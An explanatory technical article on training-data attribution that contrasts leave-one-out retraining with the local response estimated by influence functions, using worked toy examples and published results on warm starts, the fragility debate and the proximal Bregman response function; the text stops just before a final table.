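# Retraining from Scratch or Local Response: What Training-Data Attribution Should Estimate

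## What two questions can attribution ask about a training example?

Training-data attribution scores how much each training example affects a chosen behaviour of a trained machine-learning model, such as the label an image classifier gives to one photograph or the probability a language model gives to a particular sentence. Engineers use the scores to look for mislabelled data, trace a bad output to its source and decide which data to train on next. The main mathematical tool is the influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in 1974 for robust statistics, the study of how far a few odd observations can throw off an estimate. R. D. Cook and others developed related diagnostics for linear regression in the same period. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought influence functions into modern machine learning.

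The quantity an attribution method is meant to estimate is its target, and the calculation that produces the score is its estimator. The distinction matters when two methods rank the same training examples differently, which happens often. If both methods have the same target, at least one of them contains an error, but if their targets differ, both rankings may be correct. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, argue that the field too readily blames approximation error for such disagreements when the methods were estimating different quantities.

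### Training as the search for a minimum

A model contains a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights. Let θ stand for the whole list. For each training example z there is a loss L(z, θ), a number that is large when the model does badly on z. Training on N examples is a search for the weights that make the average loss as small as possible:

J(θ) = (1/N) · [L(z₁, θ) + L(z₂, θ) + … + L(z_N, θ)]

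Let θ* be the weights that minimize J. The gradient ∇J is the list of J's slopes, one for each weight. Training usually starts from some initial weights and takes many small steps downhill. At θ* every slope of J is zero, but J is an average over the training examples. Most single examples still have a nonzero gradient at θ*, so a small change to the weights could lower their own loss further. These gradients cancel when averaged.

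Removing one example leaves the other pulls unbalanced, so the minimum shifts. How far it shifts depends on the curvature of J, described by the Hessian H, the matrix of J's second derivatives. A given pull moves the minimum farther where J curves less.

### Two questions about one example

Suppose that the training set of a digit classifier contains a 7 with the label 1. How much does that image matter?

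One way to find out is to ask what a training run without the image would have produced. In leave-one-out retraining, the experimenter trains again on the remaining images and compares the two finished models. The new run is a cold start because it goes back to the initial weights. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) contains a more general version of the question: how would a metric such as test loss have changed if the same model had trained on a different dataset?

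Another way is to keep the finished classifier and ask how its present weights respond when the image counts for less. The experimenter lowers the factor by which the image's loss enters the average, part of the way or all the way to zero, and lets the weights settle again from where they are. Training onward like this is a warm start. "Local response" is the umbrella term for answers of this kind, in which the weights start from, or stay near, their present values. (The word "weight" does double duty in this literature. A model's weights are its adjustable numbers, while an example's weight is the factor on its loss.)

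Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, use "contribution" for what retraining measures, an example's effect on the model through the training process, and "sensitivity" for the local question of how the given model responds to that example. Their motive is partly practical, since someone who downloads a finished model from a public repository usually cannot rerun its training. But the two questions would still differ for a developer with unlimited computing power, because leave-one-out retraining compares two products of a training procedure, while the local response is a property of one particular set of weights. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) accordingly treats retraining as an important target but "not the only ground truth" for explaining a particular trained model.

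### From a lowered weight to a formula

The influence function is the classic estimator, and its derivation starts from the local question. The version here follows *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022), which lowers the example's weight. Koh and Liang raise the weight, so their formula has a minus sign.

Lower the weight of one example z by an amount ε. The quantity to minimise becomes

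J(θ) − ε L(z, θ)

In J the example already counts for 1/N, so setting ε = 1/N cancels its term and leaves only the other examples. (What remains still has the factor 1/N in front, where an average over N − 1 examples would have 1/(N − 1), but a constant factor does not move a minimum.) Now let θ(ε) be the minimiser for a given ε, so that θ(0) = θ*. The slope of the new objective has to be zero at its own minimum:

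∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

This equation holds for every small ε, so the rate at which its left side changes with ε must be zero too. Two things happen as ε grows: the minimiser moves, and the factor in front of the example's gradient increases. Differentiating gives

[∇²J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the bracket disappears and the first becomes H, the Hessian at θ*. Solving for the rate of change gives

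dθ/dε = H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

The last step is to follow that rate in a straight line:

θ(ε) ≈ θ* + ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

With ε = 1/N, this is the influence-function estimate of the weights after the example is removed. The inverse Hessian converts the example's gradient into a change in the weights.

Attribution usually concerns a prediction rather than the weights themselves. Multiplying the displacement by the gradient of the loss on a test point gives the estimated change in that loss, (1/N) ∇L(z_test, θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*). Koh and Liang greatly reduce the computation by first multiplying H⁻¹ by the test gradient, using iterative methods that never write out the Hessian. They compute this product once, and each training example then requires only its own gradient and one inner product. Leave-one-out retraining would require a separate training run for every example.

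### A mean as a model

An average is the smallest model that shows all of this. The data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, the only parameter is a single number θ, and the loss on each value x is (θ − x)²/2. The mean, 4, minimises the average loss, and the Hessian is 1. At θ = 4, the gradient of the loss on the value 10 is 4 − 10 = −6.

Removing the 10 leaves 1, 2 and 3, whose mean is 2. Gradient descent converges to 2 from any starting point. With a step size of one half, each step moves θ halfway to 2, so a run from the old answer of 4 passes through 3, 2.5 and 2.25, and a run from zero passes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75. The formula instead gives 4 + (1/4) · 1 · (−6) = 2.5.

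For this model, the exact minimiser is θ(ε) = (4 − 10ε)/(1 − ε). It moves gradually away from the straight line 4 − 6ε as the 10 loses its weight.

| Part of the 10's weight removed | ε | Exact minimiser | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| a quarter | 1/16 | 3.60 | 3.63 |
| half | 1/8 | 3.14 | 3.25 |
| three quarters | 3/16 | 2.62 | 2.88 |
| all | 1/4 | 2.00 | 2.50 |

The error comes entirely from the term that vanished from the bracket at ε = 0. The removed value supplied a quarter of the curvature, so the loss is flatter without it and the minimum moves further than the formula predicts. Keeping the term means dividing the formula's shift of 1.5 by 1 − 1/4, which gives the correct shift of 2. The correction shrinks with more data. If one of 100 values lies 6 above the mean, removing it lowers the mean by 6/99, or about 0.0606, while the formula gives 6/100, or 0.06.

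This repair goes back at least to 1981, when Daryl Pregibon observed that one Newton step, which uses the curvature of the remaining data, predicts leave-one-out results very well for logistic regression, a classifier that turns a weighted sum of input features into a probability. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) builds an estimator on the same idea. For logistic regression and related models, it divides each example's influence by 1 − h, where h is the share of the curvature that the example supplies. For the mean of N examples, h is 1/N.

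They tested the rescaled formula against the ordinary one on binary classification tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, removing between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the training data and refitting each time. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the true effect, while the rescaled one stayed close to it. The ordinary formula underestimated most when the model had many features for each example. On a set of dog and fish images with 2,048 features and 1,800 training examples, it became accurate only under strong regularisation, a penalty on large weights. In the cat and dog task, it also ranked some removals in the wrong order. So an influence function can be very inaccurate even in a model where there is no dispute about what it should estimate.

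### Why the starting point drops out

The mean behaves so well because its loss is strongly convex, which means the loss curves upward in every direction by at least some fixed positive amount. A strongly convex loss has exactly one minimum, so cold start and warm start both reach it if run to the end, and retraining and the local response to removal become the same thing. Wei and colleagues state that this equivalence holds if both runs minimise the same loss. Strong convexity also guarantees that H has an inverse, so the formula exists, and that θ(ε) is a single smooth path when the loss itself is smooth. The formula is the tangent to that path at ε = 0, so it matches retraining as closely as a tangent matches a curve over a distance of 1/N. For a large dataset and a modest number of features, the match is usually very close.

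Logistic regression with a squared penalty on its weights meets the condition. Bae and colleagues fitted such models to two small medical datasets, deleted one random example at a time over 20 repetitions, and found only small differences between the formula and full retraining. Li and colleagues ran a stricter check on 20,000 training examples from FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, and trained until the gradient was practically zero. They compared the ranking from exact leave-one-out removal with the ranking from very slightly increasing each example's weight. Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.980. The signs of the scores matched for only 78 per cent of the examples, so the result supports the ranking better than it supports the direction of each effect.

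One easily overlooked condition is that the local response must run to the minimum. In the same FashionMNIST model, Li and colleagues compared the inverse-Hessian response with the effect of a single gradient step from the trained weights, and the two rankings were almost unrelated (τ = 0.043). Strong convexity is therefore not enough to make a one-step response match the response at the minimum.

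The other condition is smoothness. Koh and Liang fitted a support vector machine, a classifier whose loss is zero for points safely on the correct side of the boundary and rises in a straight line for the rest. They included a penalty that guarantees a single minimum, but the influence function still greatly overestimated the effects of removal, because a loss made of straight pieces adds no curvature to the Hessian. When they used a slightly rounded version of the loss to compute influence, the predictions had a 0.95 correlation with the results of actual retraining.

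### How retraining became the yardstick

Koh and Liang opened their paper with the retraining question of how a model's predictions would change without a given training point. To test their formula, they trained logistic regression on 55,000 handwritten digits from MNIST, with 7,840 weights and a squared penalty of 0.01. They picked a test image that the model got wrong and estimated the influence of the training images on its loss. They then removed each of the 500 images with the largest estimates in turn, retraining each time. The actual changes in test loss were close to the predicted ones. A faster version of the calculation, which samples training images at random to approximate the inverse Hessian, was also accurate.

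This is good evidence for the formula in that model, but the 500 images were those the formula itself ranked highest, so the plot could not show an image with a large real effect and a small estimate. Koh and Liang reported that the pattern held for other test images. Later researchers adopted this comparison, and according to Bae and colleagues, correlation with leave-one-out retraining became a common measure of how good an influence estimate is.

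The same paper also checks the formula on a neural network, but without retraining it from scratch. Koh and Liang trained a small convolutional network, a type of network for images, with 2,616 weights on a tenth of MNIST. It had still not converged after 500,000 steps, and its Hessian had no usable inverse until they added damping, a constant on the curvature that also changes what the formula estimates. They then removed each of the 100 most influential images in turn and trained for another 30,000 steps from the finished weights. The predicted and actual changes correlated at 0.86. In a strongly convex model, training from the finished weights would lead to the same minimum as training from scratch, but this is not guaranteed for a neural network. The 0.86 is therefore evidence about the local response and leaves open how well the formula predicts a run from the initial weights.

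## Why do the two answers differ in neural networks?

A strongly convex loss has one minimum, so a cold start and a warm start reach the same weights. A neural network usually has more weights than its training data can determine. Once it fits every example, its weights can still move in many directions without worsening the fit, so the lowest points of the loss form a surface. The point a training run reaches on that surface depends on where the run starts.

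### Two weights and two examples

A model with two weights is enough to show this. It multiplies its two input numbers by w₁ and w₂ and adds the results. The training data are the input (1, 0) with target 1 and the input (0, 1) with target 1. With half the squared error as the loss, the average is

J(w₁, w₂) = (1/2) · [(w₁ − 1)²/2 + (w₂ − 1)²/2]

Gradient descent from (0, 0) raises both weights until they reach (1, 1), where the model fits both examples exactly.

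Deleting the second pair leaves only the term in w₁, so every point with w₁ = 1 is a minimum, whatever the value of w₂. A cold start from (0, 0) raises w₁ to 1, but the slope along w₂ is zero at every step, so the run ends at (1, 0). A warm start from (1, 1) is already at a minimum, so it does not move.

The influence function also gives no change. The gradient of the second example's loss is (0, w₂ − 1), which is (0, 0) at the trained weights, and multiplying it by an inverse Hessian leaves it at zero.

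| | Final weights | Prediction for the input (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pairs, from (0, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Second pair removed, cold start | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second pair removed, warm start | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Second pair removed, influence function | (1, 1) | 1 |

Vicol, Lorraine and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Implicit Bias in Overparameterized Bilevel Optimization* that gradient descent on a quadratic loss converges to the minimum nearest its starting point. Here the minima lie on the line w₁ = 1, so the run that starts at (0, 0) ends at (1, 0), and the run that starts at (1, 1) stays there because it is already on the line.

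A more exact derivative would not close this gap. If the second pair keeps any weight, even 1 per cent, training from any start still ends at (1, 1), because the gradient for w₂ is zero only at w₂ = 1. Only complete removal leaves w₂ free. The influence function correctly gives the response to a small reduction in weight, which is zero, so extrapolating from it cannot predict the result of retraining from a cold start.

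Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, can make the two targets agree in the long run without making the ordinary influence function accurate. With 0.005(w₁² + w₂²) added to J, full training ends at about (0.98, 0.98). Without the second pair, only the penalty acts on w₂, so cold and warm starts both end with w₂ = 0 if they run long enough. With a step size of one half, the original training comes within 1 per cent of its minimum in about 16 steps, while the warm start needs about 138 steps just to halve w₂. A short warm start would therefore show almost no change. The influence function predicts 0.96 for w₂, but the true value is 0. The rescaling that Rubinstein and Hopkins use for logistic regression corrects the prediction here, because the second pair supplies 98 per cent of the curvature along w₂.

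### Memorised examples

A model has memorised an example if it gets that example right only because the example was in its training data. The original model has memorised the second pair, since it predicts 1 for the input (0, 1) and the cold-started model predicts 0. Retraining from scratch therefore gives the pair a large effect. But the pair's influence score is zero for every test input, because the score is a product that includes the pair's own gradient, which is zero.

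If the training set also contains a second copy of the first pair, retraining without one copy gives the same weights from any starting point, and that copy's influence score is also zero. A zero score therefore does not distinguish an example that alone determined a weight from one the model never needed. Zero is still the right local answer in both cases, because slightly reducing either example's weight in the loss leaves the finished weights unchanged. The memorised example had its effect earlier in training, while w₂ was rising from 0 to 1.

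In real classifiers, the gradient on a training example rarely reaches exactly zero, because the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability on the correct label, and its gradient only shrinks toward zero as that probability approaches 1. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, trained an image classifier on half of a dataset and then on all of it. In the second phase, the gradients from the new images were much larger than those from the images it had already fitted. A memorised example in such a network has a small gradient, which the inverse Hessian may enlarge again where the loss is nearly flat. Its attribution score can then depend heavily on how long training ran and how much damping the estimator adds.

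### Cold and warm starts in larger models

Ash and Adams asked whether a company that receives new data every day can continue training yesterday's model. In their basic experiment, they trained one model to convergence on half of the data and then on all of it (a warm start), and another on all of it from random weights (a cold start). On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, an 18-layer ResNet (a common type of image network) trained with the Adam optimiser reached 78.0 per cent accuracy on held-out images from a cold start and 74.4 per cent from a warm one. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 41.4 and 35.0 per cent. On a set of house-number photographs, the same network's two accuracies were almost equal (93.6 and 93.5 per cent).

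The networks in the main comparison reached maximum training accuracy whether warm-started or trained from scratch, so the gap comes from which of the many solutions each run found. Warm-starting did not significantly hurt logistic regression, which has a convex loss, on any of the datasets.

With some batch sizes and learning rates, the warm-started network matched the cold-started one. Those runs took about as long as training from scratch, and their final weights had little correlation with their starting weights, so the network had to leave its old solution to match a cold start. The experiment doubles the data and compares overall accuracy, so it shows that the starting point matters, but not how much it matters when one example in 50,000 is removed.

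Vicol and colleagues found a much larger effect in a setting where the training data change repeatedly. They studied bilevel optimisation, in which an outer problem adjusts something, such as the training data, while an inner problem trains a model on the result. In one task, the goal was to compress handwritten digits into a single synthetic image with a learned label, so that a model trained only on that image would classify the original digits. The cold-start method retrained the model from its initial weights after each change to the image, while the warm-start method continued from the current weights.

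The warm-started model reached 90.8 per cent accuracy on the original digits and the cold-started one 30.7 per cent. A model retrained on the final image from the warm-start run reached only 12.9 per cent, close to guessing among ten digits. Nearly all of the warm-started model's accuracy had come from earlier versions of the image that were no longer in the training data.

Their explanation works like the two-weight example, but with many more weights. Each version of the image has its own surface of solutions, and a warm start moves the weights to a nearby point on the new surface without changing them in other directions. The weights can therefore still fit data that has been removed from training, just as w₂ stays at 1 after its example is removed.

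### The fragility result

Between 2020 and 2023, researchers disputed whether influence functions work in neural networks, and the answer depended largely on these training choices. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) tested how far Koh and Liang's result for a small convolutional network extended. They compared influence estimates with the measured effect of removing single examples in networks of increasing size, up to about 25 million weights.

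The paper by Basu and colleagues is well known as evidence that influence functions predict retraining poorly, but its main reference runs were warm starts, which continued from the trained weights. On Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each, they trained small networks for 60,000 steps, then for 7,500 more without the chosen example. For the larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, the extra training was 6 per cent as long as the original.

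They measured agreement between the two answers mainly with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and is 1 when they are identical. On Iris, where they could invert the exact Hessian, the correlation for a network with one hidden layer of five units was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. The correlation was also lower in deeper networks, and the largest curvature of the loss rose with depth.

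For the larger networks, they took the test image with the highest loss and removed, one at a time, the 40 training images with the largest estimated influence on it. These are the Spearman correlations:

| Network | MNIST, weight decay | MNIST, no weight decay | CIFAR-10, weight decay | CIFAR-10, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.35 | not run | not run |
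| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| VGG14 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.14 |

On MNIST, the correlation clearly falls as networks get larger. Weight decay helps less consistently, since three of the five networks on CIFAR-10 had higher correlations without it. Each figure comes from one test image and 40 removals. Two unrelated rankings of 40 items will often show a correlation of 0.15 or so by chance, so the lower figures are hard to tell from zero or from each other. The choice of test image also mattered. With an image of median loss instead, the correlation for ResNet-50 with weight decay on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.36 to 0.09.

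Koh and Liang tested only the images with the largest estimated influence. Basu and colleagues repeated the comparison in the same small network with 100 images from around the 30th percentile, and the correlation dropped considerably. For that network, the estimates were fairly reliable when they were high but did not reliably rank the less influential images.

Their last test used ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs. They trained a ResNet-50, picked two test images at random, and continued training for two epochs (passes through the data), leaving out one at a time the 50 training images that the formula ranked highest. The correlations were below 0.15. But when they continued for two epochs with all the data, the loss fell by 0.679 on one test image and rose by 0.066 on the other. The extra training alone could change the loss by more than removing a single photograph would.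 The reference values were therefore mostly noise, which makes this run a weak test of the influence function.

Basu and colleagues accepted a warm start as a stand-in for retraining because Koh and Liang had used one and because full retraining took too much computation to do for every network. They also compared the two procedures directly and found little difference in the weights and similar correlations with the influence estimates. The similar correlations are weak support, since two reference rankings can each correlate at 0.5 with the same influence estimates and still disagree with each other. The small difference in weights is better evidence, for the networks in which they measured it.

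If a warm start was a poor stand-in for retraining from scratch, the fragility result doesn't mean what people usually take it to mean. The formula often failed to predict a short continuation from the trained weights, so the gap between cold and warm starts cannot explain those failures. Bae and colleagues later split the disagreement between the formula and retraining into five parts, only one of which comes from the difference in starting point. They also objected that earlier tests relied on strong weight decay or training to convergence, conditions people seldom use to train networks.

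### Retraining from the initial weights

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, used cold starts. They trained small convolutional networks to tell handwritten 0s from 1s and As from Bs, with 1,000 training images for the digits and about 800 for the letters. Each leave-one-out run kept the original settings and initial weights.

They tested whether a method gives the same scores when the whole experiment is repeated with different initial weights, a different data order or a different batch size. They did not measure how well influence functions predict the outcome of leave-one-out retraining. On the digits, the influence functions from two networks with different initial weights had an average Spearman correlation of 0.014. Leave-one-out retraining did hardly better, at 0.037, and they concluded that it could not serve as a gold standard. No score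 computed from one finished network could match a reference that varies this much across random seeds. The tasks were also very easy, with accuracy between 95 and 100 per cent, so removing one image probably had a tiny effect that other differences between runs easily swamped.

K and Søgaard raised another objection to single removals, which also applies to convex models. If two nearly identical examples together hold a decision boundary in place, removing either one barely moves it, because the other remains, but removing both moves it a long way. Leave-one-out retraining therefore gives each example a small score. The memorised pair in the two-weight model has the opposite problem, because its effect shows up under retraining but not in the local response.

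### The reply to the fragility result

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, a reply to Basu and colleagues, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) argued that the tests might be causing much of the apparent failure. They repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size, with new random starts, and found no statistically significant effect of width or depth on the correlation. The largest curvature of the loss grew with network size, as Basu and colleagues had reported, but the accuracy of the estimates did not fall. Epifano and colleagues attributed the different outcome to their repetitions and statistical tests, which the original experiment lacked.

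Their experiment differed from the original. After training the whole network, they removed each of the 40 training flowers with the highest loss and continued training only the top layer, from its trained weights. Training one layer on fixed features is much closer to logistic regression, where influence functions are expected to do well. The lack of a significant effect also doesn't rule out a real one. The reply weakens the claim that size alone ruins influence estimates on Iris, but it doesn't show how well those estimates predict the response of all the weights.

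They then criticized the use of Spearman correlation to judge influence estimates. The correlation was about 0.85 for both a small network on Iris and one on MNIST, but only on Iris did the predicted changes in loss closely follow the measured ones after allowing for scale. On MNIST the two differed widely. A rank correlation ignores the size of the changes, so it can be high even when the estimates are poor. This criticism does little to defend influence functions, though, because the correlation in their own example made bad predictions look good.

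Epifano and colleagues also doubted that continuing to train from the finished weights can substitute for retraining on large datasets. During this extra training, the test loss settled smoothly on Iris but jumped sharply on MNIST, which they took as a sign that the weights had left the minimum around which the formula was computed. If so, the extra training may be the source of error when its result disagrees with the formula. But they did not retrain from scratch, and the loss curve cannot show where that would have ended.

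For larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Epifano and colleagues' results agreed with the earlier ones. The correlation was significant only for the small fully connected network on MNIST and fell sharply as the number of weights grew. They could not say exactly where or why the testing procedure fails, but they still wrote that there was no evidence that influence functions give inaccurate explanations. That claim goes further than their data allow, because a flawed test gives no evidence of accuracy either. *Generalized Influence Functions for Better Model Change Estimates* (2023) accepts both that classical influence functions often become unreliable in deep non-convex models and that some of the reported failures depend on how the evaluation was run.

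The effect of removing a single example is hard to measure because it is expected to shrink with the example's share of the average loss, which is 1/150 on Iris and 1/60,000 on MNIST. Both sides of the dispute suggested removing groups of examples from large datasets so that the effect would stand out from the noise. Basu and colleagues had already run preliminary tests of this. On Iris the estimates were accurate for small groups and poor for large ones, and for a ResNet-18 on MNIST the correlations ranged from 0.01 to 0.21 across group sizes.

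## What do influence functions estimate in a neural network?

Both sides of the fragility dispute treated some form of retraining as the correct answer and measured how far influence functions fell short of it. Bae and colleagues instead asked what influence functions do approximate when engineers compute them for neural networks, with damping and on weights that have not fully converged. They called this quantity the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the set of weights that best balances raising the loss on one example against keeping the predictions and weights close to those of the trained model.

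### Five steps from retraining to the formula

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" starts with leave-one-out retraining and changes one thing at a time until it reaches the number that an influence-function program returns. Each change shifts the result by some amount.

| Change | Name of the difference |
|---|---|
| Start from the trained weights instead of the initial ones | Warm-start gap |
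| Add a penalty for moving away from the trained weights | Proximity gap |
| Replace the training loss with a penalty for changing the model's predictions | Non-convergence gap |
| Replace the network and the loss with simpler approximations around the trained weights | Linearisation error |
| Compute the product with the inverse curvature only approximately | Solver error |

A gap is the difference between the correct answers to two different questions, so better computation cannot close it, whereas an error is the difference between an answer and a poor approximation to it. The PBRF is the answer after the first three changes, so it differs from retraining only by gaps and from the influence function only by errors.

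### Damping as a penalty on movement

Call the damping constant λ. Bae and colleagues point out that adding it to the curvature has the same effect as adding a penalty to the quantity that the weights minimise:

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θ*‖²

Here ‖θ − θ*‖² is the squared distance between the new weights and the trained ones. Setting the slope to zero and differentiating with respect to ε, as in the undamped case, gives

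dθ/dε = (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*)

where λI is the matrix that adds λ to the curvature in every direction. Suppose the loss has curvature c in some direction and the example's gradient there is g. Without damping the response is g/c, and with damping it is g/(c + λ). When c is 1 and λ is 0.001, damping changes the response by a tenth of one per cent. When c is 0.00001, the same damping shrinks it about a hundredfold.

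Damping penalizes moving the weights away from their trained values, unlike weight decay, which pulls them toward zero during training and so changes the trained model. For a quadratic loss, stopping gradient descent early has much the same effect as the damping penalty, so the damped response resembles a warm start that runs for a limited number of steps.

### A target for a partly trained model

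The derivation of the influence function assumes that the weights minimise the training loss. Engineers usually stop earlier, to save computation or to avoid overfitting. At the weights where they stop, θˢ, the average gradient is not zero. A warm start without the example then continues to lower the loss on all the other examples, and most of the change in the weights may come from the longer training. Bae and colleagues regard this part of the change as a nuisance. One way to remove it is to run the extra training twice, with and without the example, and take the difference. Their main proposal instead replaces the training loss with a similar function that already has its minimum at θˢ. The PBRF is the θ that minimises

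(1/N) · [D₁ + D₂ + … + D_N] − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Each Dᵢ in the first term measures how far the prediction for training example i has moved from the trained model's prediction. It is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss itself. Write y for the new prediction, yˢ for the trained model's prediction and t for the label. Then

D(y, yˢ) = L(y, t) − L(yˢ, t) − ∇L(yˢ, t)ᵀ (y − yˢ)

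D is the height of the loss at y above its tangent at yˢ. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, are convex in the prediction, so they never fall below their tangents and D is never negative. D is zero when the prediction has not changed. For squared error, (y − t)²/2, the label t cancels and D is (y − yˢ)²/2. Minimizing the first term is therefore like training on a copy of the dataset in which the trained model's own predictions replace the labels.

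The second term lowers the weight of the chosen example. It has a minus sign, so the total falls when the loss on that example rises. The third term is the damping penalty.

At ε = 0 only the first and third terms remain. Both are zero at θˢ and neither can be negative, so the trained weights minimize the objective no matter how early training stopped. As ε increases, only the second term pushes the weights away from θˢ.

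### Why the linearised PBRF is the influence function

The influence function follows from two simplifications around θˢ. The first treats each prediction as a linear function of the weights, and the other treats the loss as a quadratic function of the prediction. Let Aᵢ be the matrix of slopes of prediction i with respect to the weights, let Bᵢ be the curvature of the loss with respect to that prediction, and let G be the average of AᵢᵀBᵢAᵢ over the training set. The average of the divergences becomes a quadratic with curvature G, and a straight line with slope ∇L(z, θˢ) takes the place of the example's loss. Up to a constant, the objective is now

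½ (θ − θˢ)ᵀ G (θ − θˢ) − ε ∇L(z, θˢ)ᵀ (θ − θˢ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖²

Its slope is zero where (G + λI)(θ − θˢ) = ε ∇L(z, θˢ), which gives

θ = θˢ + ε (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θˢ)

This is the damped influence function with the Gauss-Newton Hessian G in place of H. Engineers usually treat G as an approximation to H that leaves out the curvature of the network itself. If the loss is convex in the predictions, G has no negative curvature, so G + λI is invertible for every positive λ.

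At θˢ, G is the exact Hessian of the Bregman divergence term in the PBRF objective. In the second derivative of each divergence D, the network's own curvature is multiplied by the slope of D with respect to the prediction, which is zero at θˢ. The formula is therefore tangent to the PBRF at ε = 0, just as the ordinary influence function is tangent to θ(ε) in a strongly convex model.

### The two-weight model, stopped halfway

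The model with two weights and two training pairs gives a numerical example of each of these differences. Its predictions for the two training inputs are w₁ and w₂, and both targets are 1. With a step size of 1, one step of gradient descent from (0, 0) reaches (0.5, 0.5). Suppose training stops there and the experimenter removes the second pair, so N = 2 and ε = 1/2.

Retraining from scratch for the same single step ends at (0.5, 0) if the remaining pair keeps its weight of 1/2 in the loss. If the loss is instead averaged over the one remaining pair, that weight doubles and the step ends at (1, 0). A warm start run to convergence ends at (1, 0.5). Only w₁ changes, because its original training stopped before convergence. The parameter w₂, which the removed pair had trained, stays at 0.5.

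For the PBRF, the part of the objective that involves w₂ is

(w₂ − 0.5)²/4 − (w₂ − 1)²/4 + (λ/2)(w₂ − 0.5)²

The slope of this expression along w₂ is 0.25 + λ(w₂ − 0.5), so the minimum is at w₂ = 0.5 − 1/(4λ), which is 0.25 when λ = 1. The other weight, w₁, stays at 0.5 because the slope along it is already zero there. For the influence function, G is 1/2 along each weight and the removed pair's gradient along w₂ is −0.5, which gives w₂ = 0.5 − 0.25/(0.5 + λ), or 0.33 when λ = 1.

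| Answer after removing the second pair | Final weights |
|---|---|
| Cold start, run to convergence | (1, 0) |
| Cold start, equal length | (0.5, 0) |
| Warm start, run to convergence | (1, 0.5) |
| Warm start with damping 1 | (0.67, 0.5) |
| PBRF with damping 1 | (0.5, 0.25) |
| Influence function with damping 1 | (0.5, 0.33) |

The PBRF, the influence function and the cold rerun of equal length all lower the prediction for the removed pair and leave the other prediction unchanged. The warm start changes the other prediction and leaves the one for the removed pair unchanged. In this model, the non-convergence argument holds up well. The difference between the PBRF's 0.25 and the influence function's 0.33 is linearisation error, which has the same cause as the error in the example of the mean. The removed pair supplies a third of the damped curvature along w₂ (0.5 out of 1.5), and dividing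 the influence function's shift of 1/6 by 1 − 1/3 gives the PBRF's shift of 1/4.

The amount of damping matters a great deal, however:

| Damping λ | w₂ in the PBRF | w₂ from the influence function |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.475 | 0.476 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.08 |
| 0.01 | −24.5 | 0.01 |

As λ approaches zero, the PBRF answer falls without limit, while the influence function approaches 0, the value in the cold rerun. By the definition of D, the removed example's divergence and its subtracted loss have the same curvature at ε = 1/N for any loss, so the curvatures cancel and leave a constant push on that example's prediction. In a network where other examples depend on the same weights, their divergence terms resist this push. In the two-weight model no other example depends on w₂, so only the damping limits it. The influence function stays finite because it uses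 the curvature at ε = 0, which still includes the removed example's contribution.

### How large the gaps are in practice

Bae and colleagues measured the five differences in models ranging from logistic regression to a small language model. For each model, they picked 20 training examples at random, removed them one at a time, and computed every answer in the chain. The cold start used the original initial weights and data order, then continued for an extra half of the original training time. The runs from the trained weights also lasted half of the original training time. The authors measured the size of each difference as the average distance between two models' outputs on the training data.

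| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearisation error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, cancer data | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Network with two hidden layers, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Eight-layer autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
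| Two-layer transformer, news text | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input, and a transformer is the type of network behind current language models. Values can be compared only within a row, because the rows have different outputs and scales. In every neural network, the three gaps account for nearly all of the total. The errors are largest in the transformer, at about 5 per cent. The non-convergence gap is also the largest of the five components in the transformer, which trained for only ten epochs because it began to overfit after a few.

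These distances are weak evidence that influence functions estimate the PBRF accurately. The PBRF objective penalises changes in the predictions, so removing one example may barely change the outputs. The influence function may also predict little change, and then the distance between the two will be tiny even if their small changes are unrelated.

Comparing rankings and relative sizes is a stricter test. For networks trained on a tenth of MNIST, Bae and colleagues correlated the influence function's predicted changes in test loss with the changes under a cold start, a warm start and the PBRF. The table gives Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, with Spearman's rank correlation in brackets.

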